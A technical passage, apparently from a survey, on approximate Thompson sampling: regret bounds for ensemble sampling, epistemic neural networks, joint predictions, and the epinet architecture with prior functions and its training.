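The square-root term on the left is the classical bound for exact Thompson sampling. It comes from comparing the reward lost in each round with the information gained about the best arm. The learner can gain at most $\ln K$ nats in total, so it cannot keep losing reward at the same rate. For $K = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the term is about 339, out of a maximum possible loss of 10,000. An informative prior would reduce it, for example to about 186 if past experience left only two equally likely candidates for the best arm.

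The order term, $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ per round, arises because $\tau$ imaginary outcomes reveal each arm's rate only approximately. It falls slowly:

| Imaginary rounds $\tau$, with $K = 10$ | Order term per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 |
| 500,000 | 0.01 |

No learner can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative up to $\tau = 50$. Wen and colleagues summarize the theorem as showing that predictions $O(K)$ steps ahead are enough, but $O(K)$ omits a large factor. At $\tau = K$, the order term is $\sqrt{K/2}$ per round. Their more exact condition is $\tau \ge K/\epsilon$, which requires many rounds when $\epsilon$ is small.

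This is partly because the proof adds up the estimation errors of all $K$ arms. A standard bound on the largest of the $K$ errors would replace the order term with $\sqrt{2 \ln K/\tau}$, which would fall to 0.01 after about 46,000 imaginary rounds. That is still far more than the two rounds needed in the example with one unknown arm.

The prediction-error term, $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ per round, has the same form as the guarantee for a one-shot decision. Keeping it at 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.00005 nats. At $\tau = 500{,}000$ and ten arms, that bound applies to a joint prediction of five million labels. Raising $\tau$ also makes the bound harder to meet, because the divergence of a joint prediction cannot fall as labels are added. An ensemble represents a finite number of environments, so if the true rates can take any value between 0 and 1, its divergence grows without limit as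 $\tau$ rises.

In principle, a learner whose joint predictions are accurate enough can explore almost as well as exact Thompson sampling, however it represents uncertainty. The theorem does not guarantee that any network reaches the required accuracy, or that a network that falls short will explore badly. Its condition must also hold on the histories that the learner's own choices produce, which nobody can check in advance. Drawing the rates in step 2 can also take a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues suggest using each arm's average over the imaginary rounds instead, and conjecture that a similar bound holds. With $\tau = 1$, this shortcut becomes the flawed rule of sampling a single next outcome per arm.

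For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound grows linearly with $T$. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) cites an earlier proof that a constant error in the posterior can cause linear regret. It also shows that $\sqrt T$ regret is preserved if the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors in episode $l$ shrinks in proportion to $1/l$. At this rate, the divergence allowed in episode 10,000 is one hundredth of that allowed in episode 100.

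### How many models an ensemble needs

Ensembles are a practical way to approximate Thompson sampling. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed keeping a fixed set of models, picking one at random in each round and taking the action with the highest value under that model. Each model assigns values to all actions at once, so sampling a model preserves the dependence between those values. Separate theoretical work addresses how large the ensemble has to be.

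Most of the theory concerns linear bandits, in which $d$ numbers describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Each model in the ensemble starts with its own random weights. It trains on every observed reward plus its own random noise, which is drawn once per reward and then kept fixed. In directions that the data cover well, the noise largely averages out and the models make similar predictions. In other directions, their predictions still differ because their starting weights did.

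Lu and Van Roy published a regret bound, but its proof contained an error. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) trace the error to the final comparison with Thompson sampling. The proof considered the actions that Thompson sampling would take given the data the ensemble had collected, and treated their regret as that of Thompson sampling run from the start, which would have collected different data.

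Qin and colleagues then gave the first rigorous regret bound for ensembles. Their underlying theorem covers any learner in a linear bandit with normally distributed weights and noise. It limits regret to a Thompson sampling term plus an amount that depends on how far the learner's probabilities of picking each action are from the posterior probabilities that each is best. Errors in predicted outcomes do not increase the bound if they leave the choice of action unchanged. With $K$ actions, $d$ dimensions and $T$ rounds, an ensemble needs about $KT/d$ models to match Thompson sampling, which is 100,000 models for 100 actions, 10 dimensions and 10,000 rounds.

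Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, objected that an ensemble which grows in proportion to the number of rounds defeats the purpose of the method. They reduced the requirement to the order of $d \ln T$, at the price of a worse regret bound. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, removed that penalty and matched the usual frequentist bound for Thompson sampling, $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithms. The table leaves out constants, and its regret column also omits logarithms of $T$:

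| Result | Sufficient ensemble size | Size for $d=10$, $K=100$, $T=10{,}000$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | $KT/d$ | 100,000 | $\sqrt{dT}$, Bayesian |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | $d\ln T$ | 92 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | $d\ln T$ | 92 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

The constants in the 2026 theorem are large enough to matter in practice. It requires at least $2000\,d\ln(T/\delta)$ models and holds with probability $1-4\delta$. For $d = 10$ dimensions, $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 276,000 models, far more than the number of rounds. The theorem shows how the required ensemble size grows, but developers cannot use it to choose a size.

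Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári also show that an ensemble can be too small. With $d/2$ models or fewer, there are linear bandits in which the regret is at least a quarter of the number of rounds, with probability at least one half. In their example, the possible actions fill a ball, so every action the algorithm chooses lies in the space spanned by the models' starting weights. The algorithm never tries the remaining directions, and the best action may lie mostly in those.

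*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026), the latest improvement, makes the sufficient ensemble size depend less on the number of rounds. The method redraws all the models' noise whenever the data for some direction have grown by a set factor, but keeps the observations. With the paper's settings, this happens fewer than 40 times for 10 dimensions and 10,000 rounds. The sufficient size falls to the order of $d \ln d + d\ln\ln T$, or 45 in this example, ignoring constants. The regret bound stays at $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for arbitrary action sets and improves to $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for finite ones. In the paper's experiments, the method had regret comparable to that of other randomized methods and used substantially smaller ensembles than earlier versions.

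These frequentist proofs require a fixed share of the models to be optimistic, meaning that they predict at least as much reward as the best action actually gives. That share is one tenth in the 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues. The ensemble does not have to resemble the posterior. To make enough models optimistic, the algorithms enlarge the random noise well beyond what Bayesian inference would prescribe. This deliberately overstates epistemic uncertainty, which joint log loss would penalize. Accurate joint predictions can therefore lead to good exploration, but a learner with less accurate ones can also have a guarantee.

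Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári acknowledge that ensembles have no clear advantage in linear bandits, where exact Thompson sampling takes little computation. They regard the linear case as a test of whether the method is sound. Ensembles are mainly useful in deep learning, where exact sampling is impossible and these theorems do not apply.

### Beyond linear rewards

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) bounds the regret of an approximate Thompson sampler that trains a nonlinear model from a random starting point. In exact Thompson sampling, the true function and the sampled one have the same distribution given the data, so their predicted maxima are equal on average. This equality is not guaranteed for a trained network, so the analysis must control the model's error at the true optimum. That error is certain to vanish only if the learner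 tries that point often enough.

Cai and colleagues use a sequence model, which predicts the next outcome from those before it. Their learner generates each action's missing future outcomes one at a time, feeding each back into the model, and picks the action with the best completed record. This uses the full joint prediction, so it avoids the failure of sampling a single outcome. They prove that the model's prediction loss on offline data controls the Bayesian regret. Developers can measure that loss before deployment, unlike the divergence in Theorem 5.1, but they need data from many earlier tasks of the same kind.

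Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to decisions that depend on who the user is. They assume that the outcomes of different actions are independent given the available background information, such as the text of the articles, and describe this as a simplification that lets them model each action separately. This assumption rules out the case of 1,000 actions with a shared value, unless the background information reveals that value.

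## What an epistemic neural network is

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a network with one extra input that lets it make joint predictions. An ordinary network with parameters $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$. An ENN computes $f_\theta(x, z)$, where the epistemic index $z$ is a random draw from a fixed reference distribution $P_Z$, such as a standard normal distribution. Each value of $z$ selects one function from inputs to outputs. Ideally these functions agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

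Training changes $\theta$ but not $P_Z$, so $\theta$ must hold everything the network has learned, including how uncertain its predictions should be. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025), a paper on choosing which molecules to test, notes that an ENN averages over $z$ rather than over its parameters. Joint predictions can therefore take little compute, since $z$ may consist of a few numbers while the network has millions of weights.

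### The joint prediction

In classification, the output is a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Osband and colleagues define the joint prediction of an ENN as

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int_z P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_\theta(x_t, z)\bigr)_{y_t}$$

To compute the joint probability, we multiply the probabilities that the function selected by each $z$ gives to the labels, then average these products over $z$. We can multiply because the labels are independent once the function is known. The product of marginals instead averages over $z$ separately for each input, then multiplies the averages.

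The formula has the same form as de Finetti's theorem, with $z$ as the hidden quantity, so any ENN's joint predictions are consistent with one another. Reordering the inputs along with their labels doesn't change the joint probability, and summing over the possible values of the last label gives the prediction for the remaining ones. Although labels for different inputs can be negatively related, as with films 1 and 2 in the recommendation example, two labels for the same input never can, because $E[p^2]$ is at least $E[p]^2$.

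### One index for the whole batch

Suppose training leaves two equally likely functions. On both of two inputs, one function gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The marginal prediction for each input is 0.5. The joint prediction depends on whether both inputs use the same $z$:

| Labels | Same $z$ for both inputs | New $z$ for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
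| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

With a shared $z$, the probability of two 1s is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. If the first label is 1, the probability that the second is also 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. With a new $z$ for each input, that probability stays at 0.5, because the integral splits into separate integrals for each input, giving the product of the marginals.

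This mistake is easy to miss because it leaves accuracy, calibration and marginal log loss unchanged. It matters more when the joint prediction covers more inputs. If the same two functions apply to ten inputs and all ten labels are 1, the joint log loss is 1.75 nats with a shared $z$ and 6.93 nats when $z$ is redrawn for each input.

The mistake can arise in practice with dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units. The mask is the pattern of units left on. Developers first used dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. If they leave it on when making predictions, the outputs vary with the mask, so the mask serves as $z$. If one unit raises the probability of label 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 and dropout removes it half the time, the network is equivalent to the two functions above. Standard software draws a new mask for every input in a batch, which produces the right-hand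 column of the table. To get the left-hand column, a developer must apply one mask to the whole batch, then repeat with other masks and average the products.

The same rule applies to decisions, so a Thompson sampler has to compare all its actions under one $z$. In tasks that take several steps, the agent in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* draws $z$ at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task) and keeps it until the end. An agent that redrew $z$ at every step might head towards a place to which one function assigns a high value, then turn back because the next function assigns it a lower one.

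Programs estimate the integral from a finite number of draws. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues draw 1,000 models, compute the probability each one gives to the whole batch of labels, and average these probabilities. With too few draws, the measured log loss is too high on average. In the example with two inputs and labels 1, 1, the true loss is 0.89 nats, but an estimate from a single draw is either 0.21 or 4.61 nats and averages 2.41.

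The average must also be over probabilities, not over the scores that go into the softmax. If two equally likely functions give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the correct marginal prediction is 0.7. Averaging their scores first gives 0.75 and removes the disagreement between the functions, which the joint prediction depends on.

An ENN can share $z$ across inputs and still get the relations between their outputs wrong. In a regression experiment in an early version of *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of a 30-member ensemble's predictions. With a single pass, the small network matches the ensemble's accuracy on a test that compares predictions one input at a time. The simplest way to turn such a network into an ENN is $f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)z$, where $z$ is a single normally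 distributed number. If every input shares $z$, one noiseless observation reveals $z$ and hence the output at every other input, whereas if each input has its own $z$, an observation reveals nothing about the outputs at other inputs. Both versions give the same marginal predictions, and neither reproduces how the ensemble's predictions vary together.

### Existing methods as ENNs

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that every existing method for representing uncertainty in deep learning can be written as an ENN, and that writing a method this way does not improve it. The common form mainly makes the methods easier to compare, because the same code can sample $z$ and score the result. Their benchmarks include five of these methods.

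In a deep ensemble, $z$ is the number of a member, drawn uniformly from 1 to $K$, and $f_\theta(x,z)$ is the output of member $z$. In the basic version, the members, also called particles, differ only in their random starting weights. Some versions also give each member its own random reweighting of the training data, or add a fixed random function, called a prior function, to its output. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) notes that an ensemble needs $K$ times as many parameters as one network and provides only $K$ samples. The limit on samples matters more as the number of labels predicted jointly rises. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and ten fully confident members can give a positive probability to at most ten of them.

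Dropout adds no parameters, and a network with 100 hidden units has $2^{100}$ possible masks. But the distribution of masks stays the same as data accumulate, so only the weights can reduce the variation. Suppose a network has a single weight that dropout removes half the time, and is trained with squared error on noiseless data from the line $y = 3x$. The output is always 0 when the weight is removed, so training makes the output exactly $3x$ when the weight is kept. The network's prediction is then 0 or $3x$ with equal probability, however many examples it sees. Larger networks can reduce this effect by spreading a function over many units, but the remaining variation does not measure how much data the network has seen.

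Bayes by backprop learns a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ for every weight. The index contains one standard normal number $z_i$ per weight, and the sampled weight is $m_i + s_i z_i$. Training minimizes the expected prediction loss plus the KL divergence between this distribution of weights and a prior. The method stores only twice as many numbers as an ordinary network, but it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The output should be certain for the input (1, 1) and uncertain for (1, −1). But with independent weights, its variance is $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ for both inputs, so the method must be wrong about at least one of them.

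Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SGMCMC) adds random noise to gradient descent, so that training keeps moving among plausible sets of weights instead of settling on one. Over a long enough run, it visits sets of weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The index selects one of the sets saved during training. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues run 500,000 training batches, discard the first 100,000 and save the weights every 1,000 steps, which leaves about 400 networks. They note that the method should approach exact Bayesian inference given enough computation. Strictly, the step size would also have to shrink towards zero, but theirs is constant. They left the method out of their bandit experiments because it needed several orders of magnitude too much computation for a learner that must update after every action.

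A hypermodel is a second network $g$ that takes $z$ and returns all the weights of a base network, an ordinary network that makes the prediction. The linear version is $g(z) = c + Bz$, where training sets the vector $c$ and the matrix $B$. This version includes two of the methods above as special cases. If $B$ is diagonal, the result is Bayes by backprop. If $z$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 and $c$ is zero, each column of $B$ holds the weights of one ensemble member. With a general $B$ and a short $z$, the weights can vary together, but only in as many directions as $z$ has entries.

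The definition of an ENN does not require the output to depend on $z$, and an ordinary network is an ENN that does not use it. Training therefore has to preserve the variation with $z$. If it minimizes the same loss on the same labels for every $z$, all the functions may converge to the same one. To prevent this in regression with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, hypermodel training attaches a fixed random vector $\zeta_t$ of length 1 to each example and replaces the label $y_t$ with $y_t + \sigma\,\zeta_t^\top z$. For any one example, the added term has the same standard deviation as the real noise. Each $z$ thus has its own noisy copy of the data, as each model does in ensemble sampling.

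The storage costs are easy to compare for a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs, which has 2,802 weights and biases:

| Method | Numbers stored | Functions available |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2,802 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 28,020 | 10 |
| Dropout on hidden units | 2,802 | up to $2^{100}$ |
| Bayes by backprop | 5,604 | unlimited |
| SGMCMC, 400 saved networks | 1,120,800 | 400 |
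| Linear hypermodel, $z$ of length 7 | 22,416 | unlimited |

In all five methods, each sampled function requires a full pass through a network. Averaging over 1,000 functions to make a joint prediction therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, though a method may have fewer functions to average. The epinet, a small network added to a base network, was designed to avoid most of this extra computation.

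### ENNs and Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, ideally updated by Bayes' rule as data arrive. To make a prediction, one draws a set of weights and runs the network with them. Osband and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, for a given base network, every Bayesian neural network can be written as an ENN, but not every ENN can be written as a Bayesian neural network.

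The proof of the positive half uses a transport map, a function $g$ that turns random draws of $z$ into draws from any desired distribution of weights. For example, if $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and a weight should be 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, $g$ can return 0 when $z$ is below 0.3 and 1 otherwise. With several weights, $g$ can generate the first, then the second given the first, and so on. Running the base network with the weights $g(z)$ gives an ENN, in effect a hypermodel with an unrestricted $g$. Since a single $z$ fixes all the weights, the ENN's joint predictions match those of the Bayesian network at every order. The proof shows only that $g$ exists, and finding it can be as hard as computing the posterior.

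For the negative half, take a linear base network $w^\top x$ and add a term that depends on $z$ alone:

$$f_\theta(x, z) = w^\top x + z$$

When $x$ is zero, a linear function returns 0 whatever its weights, so a Bayesian neural network built on this base assigns probability 1 to an output of 0. The ENN instead returns the random value $z$, so no distribution over $w$ can reproduce its predictions.

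A critic can reply that the base network was too small. With an intercept, it would be $w^\top x + b$, and a normal distribution over $b$ would reproduce the ENN exactly. The same argument works for any ENN, because one can treat $\theta$ and $z$ together as the weights of a larger network. Osband and colleagues made this argument in the early version of their paper, where they described ENNs and Bayesian neural networks as mathematically equivalent. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2023, they instead say that the epinet does not fit the traditional framework of Bayesian neural networks. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* makes the milder claim that some ENNs cannot be expressed "naturally" as Bayesian ones.

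These statements are compatible, because the theorem holds for a fixed base network and the equivalence allows the base network to grow. The theorem therefore does not show that ENNs can make predictions that no Bayesian neural network can make. It matters in practice to developers who already have a large trained network, because they can add a small term that depends on $z$ without describing uncertainty as a distribution over the existing weights.

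### Judging predictions instead of weights

The ENN approach evaluates a method by its predictions, not by whether its distribution over weights is correct. One reason is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the 50 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent sets. If a network has spare units, there is a continuous range of equivalent sets. For example, if two units have identical inputs and their outgoing weights are $a$ and $1-a$, their combined effect is the same for every $a$, so no amount of data can determine $a$. Papernotes' paper summary *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* reports that the posterior over weights can stay uncertain even when the data fully identify the function. This remaining uncertainty doesn't affect any prediction or decision.

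Judging a method by its predictions also separates how well it approximates the posterior from how well it performs on a task, which debates about Bayesian deep learning often combine. A method may approximate the posterior well but do badly on a task because the prior was unsuitable, or do well despite a poor approximation. When the data-generating process is known, researchers can measure the quality of the approximation directly, without settling whether the method counts as Bayesian. The guarantee for one-shot decisions likewise depends only on the joint prediction.

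ENNs lack an automatic rule for learning from new data because, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* notes, they do not generally update by Bayes' rule. A developer could apply the rule to $z$ by giving more weight to the functions that predicted the new labels well. In the two-function example, a label of 1 raises the weight of the first function from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which matches the joint prediction. But after five labels of 1, that function has 99.998 per cent of the weight. An ensemble updated this way soon relies on a single member and can learn nothing further, even if that member is wrong. Developers therefore usually continue training $\theta$ by gradient descent.

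The prior is also harder to identify in an ENN than in a Bayesian neural network, which has an explicit prior over weights, although it is often difficult to tell what that prior implies about functions. An ENN's architecture, starting weights, any prior functions and training penalties all affect how much its predictions vary where data are lacking. The paper on molecular designs describes a penalty on the distance between the trained parameters and their starting values, which keeps the network closer to its initial predictions. No formula gives the right strength for this penalty, so developers have to tune it by testing predictions. An ENN that does well in these tests may still be overconfident on kinds of input that the tests did not include.

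## The epinet, its architecture and training

An epinet is a small network that turns a base network into an ENN. The base network works as before and never receives the epistemic index $z$. The epinet takes in $z$ and some of the values computed inside the base network, and adds an amount that depends on $z$ to the base network's scores. Osband and colleagues designed it to match the joint predictions of a large ensemble with little more computation than a single network.

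### Base output, learnable part and prior function

Let $\mu_\zeta(x)$ be the base network's output for input $x$, and let $\phi_\zeta(x)$ be its features, usually the values in its last hidden layer. The output of the whole ENN is

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \mu_\zeta(x) + \sigma_\eta\bigl(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z\bigr)$$

The parameters $\theta$ consist of $\zeta$ for the base network and $\eta$ for the epinet. The index $z$ has $D_Z$ independent standard normal entries. The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat the features as constants when it computes weight updates.

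The epinet is itself the sum of two networks. With $\tilde x$ for the features,

$$\sigma_\eta(\tilde x, z) = \sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x, z) + \sigma^P(\tilde x, z)$$

The learnable network $\sigma^L_\eta$ starts with outputs close to zero and changes during training. The prior network $\sigma^P$ is a prior function with fixed random weights. Before training, nearly all of the output's variation with $z$ comes from the prior network.

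The learnable network has the form

$$\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x, z) = \mathrm{mlp}_\eta([\tilde x, z])^\top z$$

Here mlp is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, that takes the features and the index as inputs and returns $D_Z$ numbers for each class. The epinet multiplies these numbers by the matching entries of $z$ and adds the products. For example, if $z = (1, -0.5)$ and the perceptron returns 0.4 and 0.2 for "rabbit", the score for "rabbit" rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

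*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), a paper on recommending new items, traces this form to linear bandits and calls its extension to neural networks ad hoc, although it performs well. A standard way to draw plausible weights in a linear bandit is to add a matrix times a standard normal vector $z$ to the mean weights. The predicted reward for an action $x$ is then a mean term plus $z^\top \eta x$, where $\eta$ is a matrix. The epinet replaces this matrix with a perceptron.

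For small problems, Osband and colleagues build the prior function from $D_Z$ small random networks $p^1, p^2, \dots$, one for each entry of the index:

$$\sigma^P(x,z) = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{D_Z} p^i(x)\, z_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is the prior scale. Because the entries of $z$ are independent with variance 1, the covariance between the prior outputs for one class at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $\alpha^2 \sum_i p^i(x)\,p^i(x')$. The random networks therefore determine which outputs rise and fall together before training. Their number also limits how freely the outputs can vary. With eight networks, the eight entries of $z$ determine the prior function for a class at every input, so its values at eight inputs generally determine its value at a ninth.

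### Many samples from one pass

Since $z$ enters only through the epinet, the base network's output and features are the same for every $z$. To sample 1,000 functions, a program runs the base network once and the epinet 1,000 times. If an epinet pass takes 0.1 per cent of the computation of a base pass, the 1,000 samples take about as much computation as two base passes. The networks $p^i$ in the prior function do not take $z$ as an input either, so they also run once per input, and each new sample only changes the weights in their sum.

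Osband and colleagues find that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 1,000 epinet passes account for less than half of the total arithmetic operations. The joint log loss kept improving beyond 1,000 samples, but with more computation. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* reports drawing 5,000 joint samples for 50,000 molecules in 13 seconds on one graphics processor. Its search for strong molecules was less efficient with only ten samples.

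### The training loop

Training uses standard tools and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and several values of $z$.
2. Run the base network once on the batch to get its outputs and features.
3. For every pairing of an example with a $z$, add the learnable and prior outputs to the base output and compute the loss.
4. Average the losses and change the trainable weights by gradient descent.

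For one example and one $z$, the loss is the usual log loss plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay:

$$-\ln \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i,z)\bigr)_{y_i} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The training loop averages the log loss over $z$, so the network's prediction at each $z$ has to fit the labels separately. To score a finished prediction, one would instead average the probabilities over $z$ before taking the log loss.

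Osband and colleagues used different versions of the design for the Neural Testbed and for ImageNet, where the base was a ResNet, a standard image network:

| Setting | Neural Testbed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 2 hidden layers of 50 units, trained with the epinet | Pretrained ResNet, frozen |
| Features | Input and last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
| Index dimension $D_Z$ | 8 | 30 |
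| Learnable network | 2 hidden layers of 15 units | 1 hidden layer of 50 units |
| Prior function | 8 networks with 2 hidden layers of 5 units | Untrained copy of the learnable design, plus 30 small image networks |
| Prior scale | Adjusted to the problem | 1 |
| Values of $z$ per step | 8 | 5 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | Gradient descent with momentum, 0.1 |

On a Testbed problem with two inputs and two classes, the learnable network adds 1,411 weights and biases to the base network's 2,802, and the prior function adds 456. The three networks together have about a sixth as many parameters as an ensemble of ten. On ImageNet, the epinet was trained for 9 passes through the data, after the ResNet had been trained for 90. Most of the learnable network's weights are in its output layer, which has 50 × 30 × 1,000 = 1.5 million of them for 1,000 classes. With a single output,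 as in a reward model, that layer would have only 1,500.

### What the stop-gradient protects

Without the stop-gradient, training could change the base network's features to suit the epinet. Osband and colleagues use it because, in their experience, it made training more reliably produce models that did well on new data. *E-PINNs* (2025), which adds epinets to networks that solve physical equations, explains that the stop-gradient keeps posterior information from leaking into the prior when both networks train together.

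The features still change as the base network learns, so a prior function that takes them as input would drift even though its own weights are fixed. The two designs above avoid this because on the Testbed the random networks take the raw input, and on ImageNet the base network is frozen.

### How a loss on single labels shapes joint predictions

Every term in the training loss concerns one input and one label. Nothing in it rewards the network for relating two inputs correctly, so it is puzzling that the result should make good joint predictions. Squared loss in regression makes the mechanism easiest to see. Averaged over $z$, the loss on one example is

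$$E_z\bigl[(f(x,z)-y)^2\bigr] = \bigl(E_z[f(x,z)]-y\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_z\bigl(f(x,z)\bigr)$$

The variance term pushes the functions towards agreement at the training inputs. Log loss tends to do the same, because the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. So the loss removes variation where there are labels, and the variation that remains elsewhere comes from the prior function.

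Suppose that $z$ is a single number and that the network has seen one label, a 3 at input A:

| Input | Base output | Prior function | Learned correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, labelled | 3 | $2z$ | $-2z$ | 3 |
| B, similar to A | 2.8 | $2z$ | $-1.5z$ | $2.8 + 0.5z$ |
| C, unlike A | 0 | $-z$ | 0 | $-z$ |

The ENN now has no uncertainty about A, a little about B and more about C. It also predicts that its errors on B and C will be in opposite directions, so a label for B would change its prediction for C. The training loss never involved B or C, so the link between them comes from the prior function and from how far the correction learned at A carries over to B. The link is correct only if both suit the problem.

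### Where prior functions come from

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the idea for ensembles, focusing on agents that have not yet found any reward. If every ensemble member trains on rewards of zero, they may all learn to predict zero everywhere, and then no action looks worth trying.

Their remedy gives each member $k$ its own random function $p_k$ and trains only $f_k$ in the sum $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$. In places the agent has visited, the sum fits the zero rewards observed there. Elsewhere, $p_k$ still affects the prediction, so some members predict a positive reward, and an agent that follows one of them will explore those places. Each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data.

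They compared this with pulling each member's weights towards a random starting point. In linear regression with normally distributed noise, both methods produce exact samples from the posterior. In deep reinforcement learning, adding a prior function worked significantly better. They suggest this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes sense to state prior beliefs about the outputs. Starting weights also affect how well training goes, and with a separate prior function they don't have to serve as the prior too.

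An ensemble has a separate network to correct each prior function, whereas an epinet has one learnable network that must produce the right correction for every $z$. This saves memory, but the single network has a harder function to learn.

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied how much prior functions contribute. According to *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, they found that ensembles with prior functions did much better than plain ensembles, especially when data were scarce.

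### Adding noise to the labels

Prior functions alone leave too little uncertainty at inputs with noisy labels. One noisy measurement does not determine the true value, but training without added noise pushes the trained functions toward the same prediction at that input. Bootstrapping, which means refitting a model to randomly altered copies of its data, restores some of the variation among their predictions.

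For regression, Osband and colleagues perturb the labels as in hypermodel training, replacing $y_i$ with $y_i + s\,c_i^\top z$, where $c_i$ is a random unit vector fixed for each example and $s$ is the standard deviation of the real noise. Redrawing $c_i$ at every step would make the added noise average out, and the functions for different $z$ would converge again.

The classification version uses example $i$ for a given $z$ only if $c_i^\top z$ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that a fraction $p$ of examples is left out on average. At $p = 0.5$ the threshold is zero, so each $z$ uses about half of the data and $-z$ uses the other half.

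According to Osband and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that such perturbation can help when labels are noisy and the amount of noise varies between inputs. Image benchmarks have little label noise, since identical images nearly always have the same label. Osband and colleagues used the plain loss without bootstrapping in their Testbed and ImageNet experiments, although some Testbed problems have noisy labels.

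### A proof for linear regression

Osband and colleagues prove that a prior function and noisy labels together can reproduce exact Bayesian inference in one setting (Theorem 4). The true function is $\nu^\top x$, where each entry of the unknown vector $\nu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_0$. Labels add normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The epinet is linear too:

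$$f(x,z) = \zeta^\top x + z^\top \eta\, x + s_0\, z^\top P_0\, x$$

The columns of the fixed matrix $P_0$ are random unit vectors, and training fits $\zeta$ and $\eta$. The loss is the squared error on the perturbed labels, averaged over $z$ and summed over examples, plus a penalty of $s^2/s_0^2$ times the squared norm of the weights. By the theorem, the distribution of $f(\cdot,z)$ converges to the exact posterior distribution of the true function as the index dimension grows.

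Averaging over $z$ splits the squared error on each example into two separate parts:

$$(\zeta^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \bigl\lVert (\eta + s_0P_0)\,x_i - s\,c_i \bigr\rVert^2$$

The part with $\zeta$ is ordinary penalized regression, and its solution is exactly the posterior mean for any index dimension. The part with $\eta$ is a regression on the random vectors $c_i$ and never involves the labels. Its solution is

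$$\hat\eta + s_0P_0 = \Bigl(\frac{1}{s}\sum_i c_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{s_0}P_0\Bigr)\hat\Sigma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \Bigl(\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{s_0^2}I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the exact posterior covariance. The published proof has $P_0$ on the left where it should have $s_0P_0$. The error makes no difference when $s_0 = 1$, and the theorem still holds after the correction.

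The last step of the proof multiplies the left-hand matrix by its own transpose, which gives the covariance of the epinet's weights. Random vectors of length 1 are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the inner products of different vectors approach zero as $D_Z$ grows. The remaining terms are $\hat\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat\Sigma = \hat\Sigma$.

### The one-dimensional case

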